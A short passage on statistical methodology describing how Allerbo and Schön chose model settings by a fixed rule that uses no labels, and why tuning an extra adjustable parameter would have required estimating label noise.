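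The distinction applies even to the work of Allerbo and Schön, who added the labels only at the end. They chose a model's settings by a fixed rule that uses no labels. They considered adding an adjustable number to the rule to make the models more cautious or more flexible, but tuning it would have required estimating how noisy the labels are, which can't be done without the labels.
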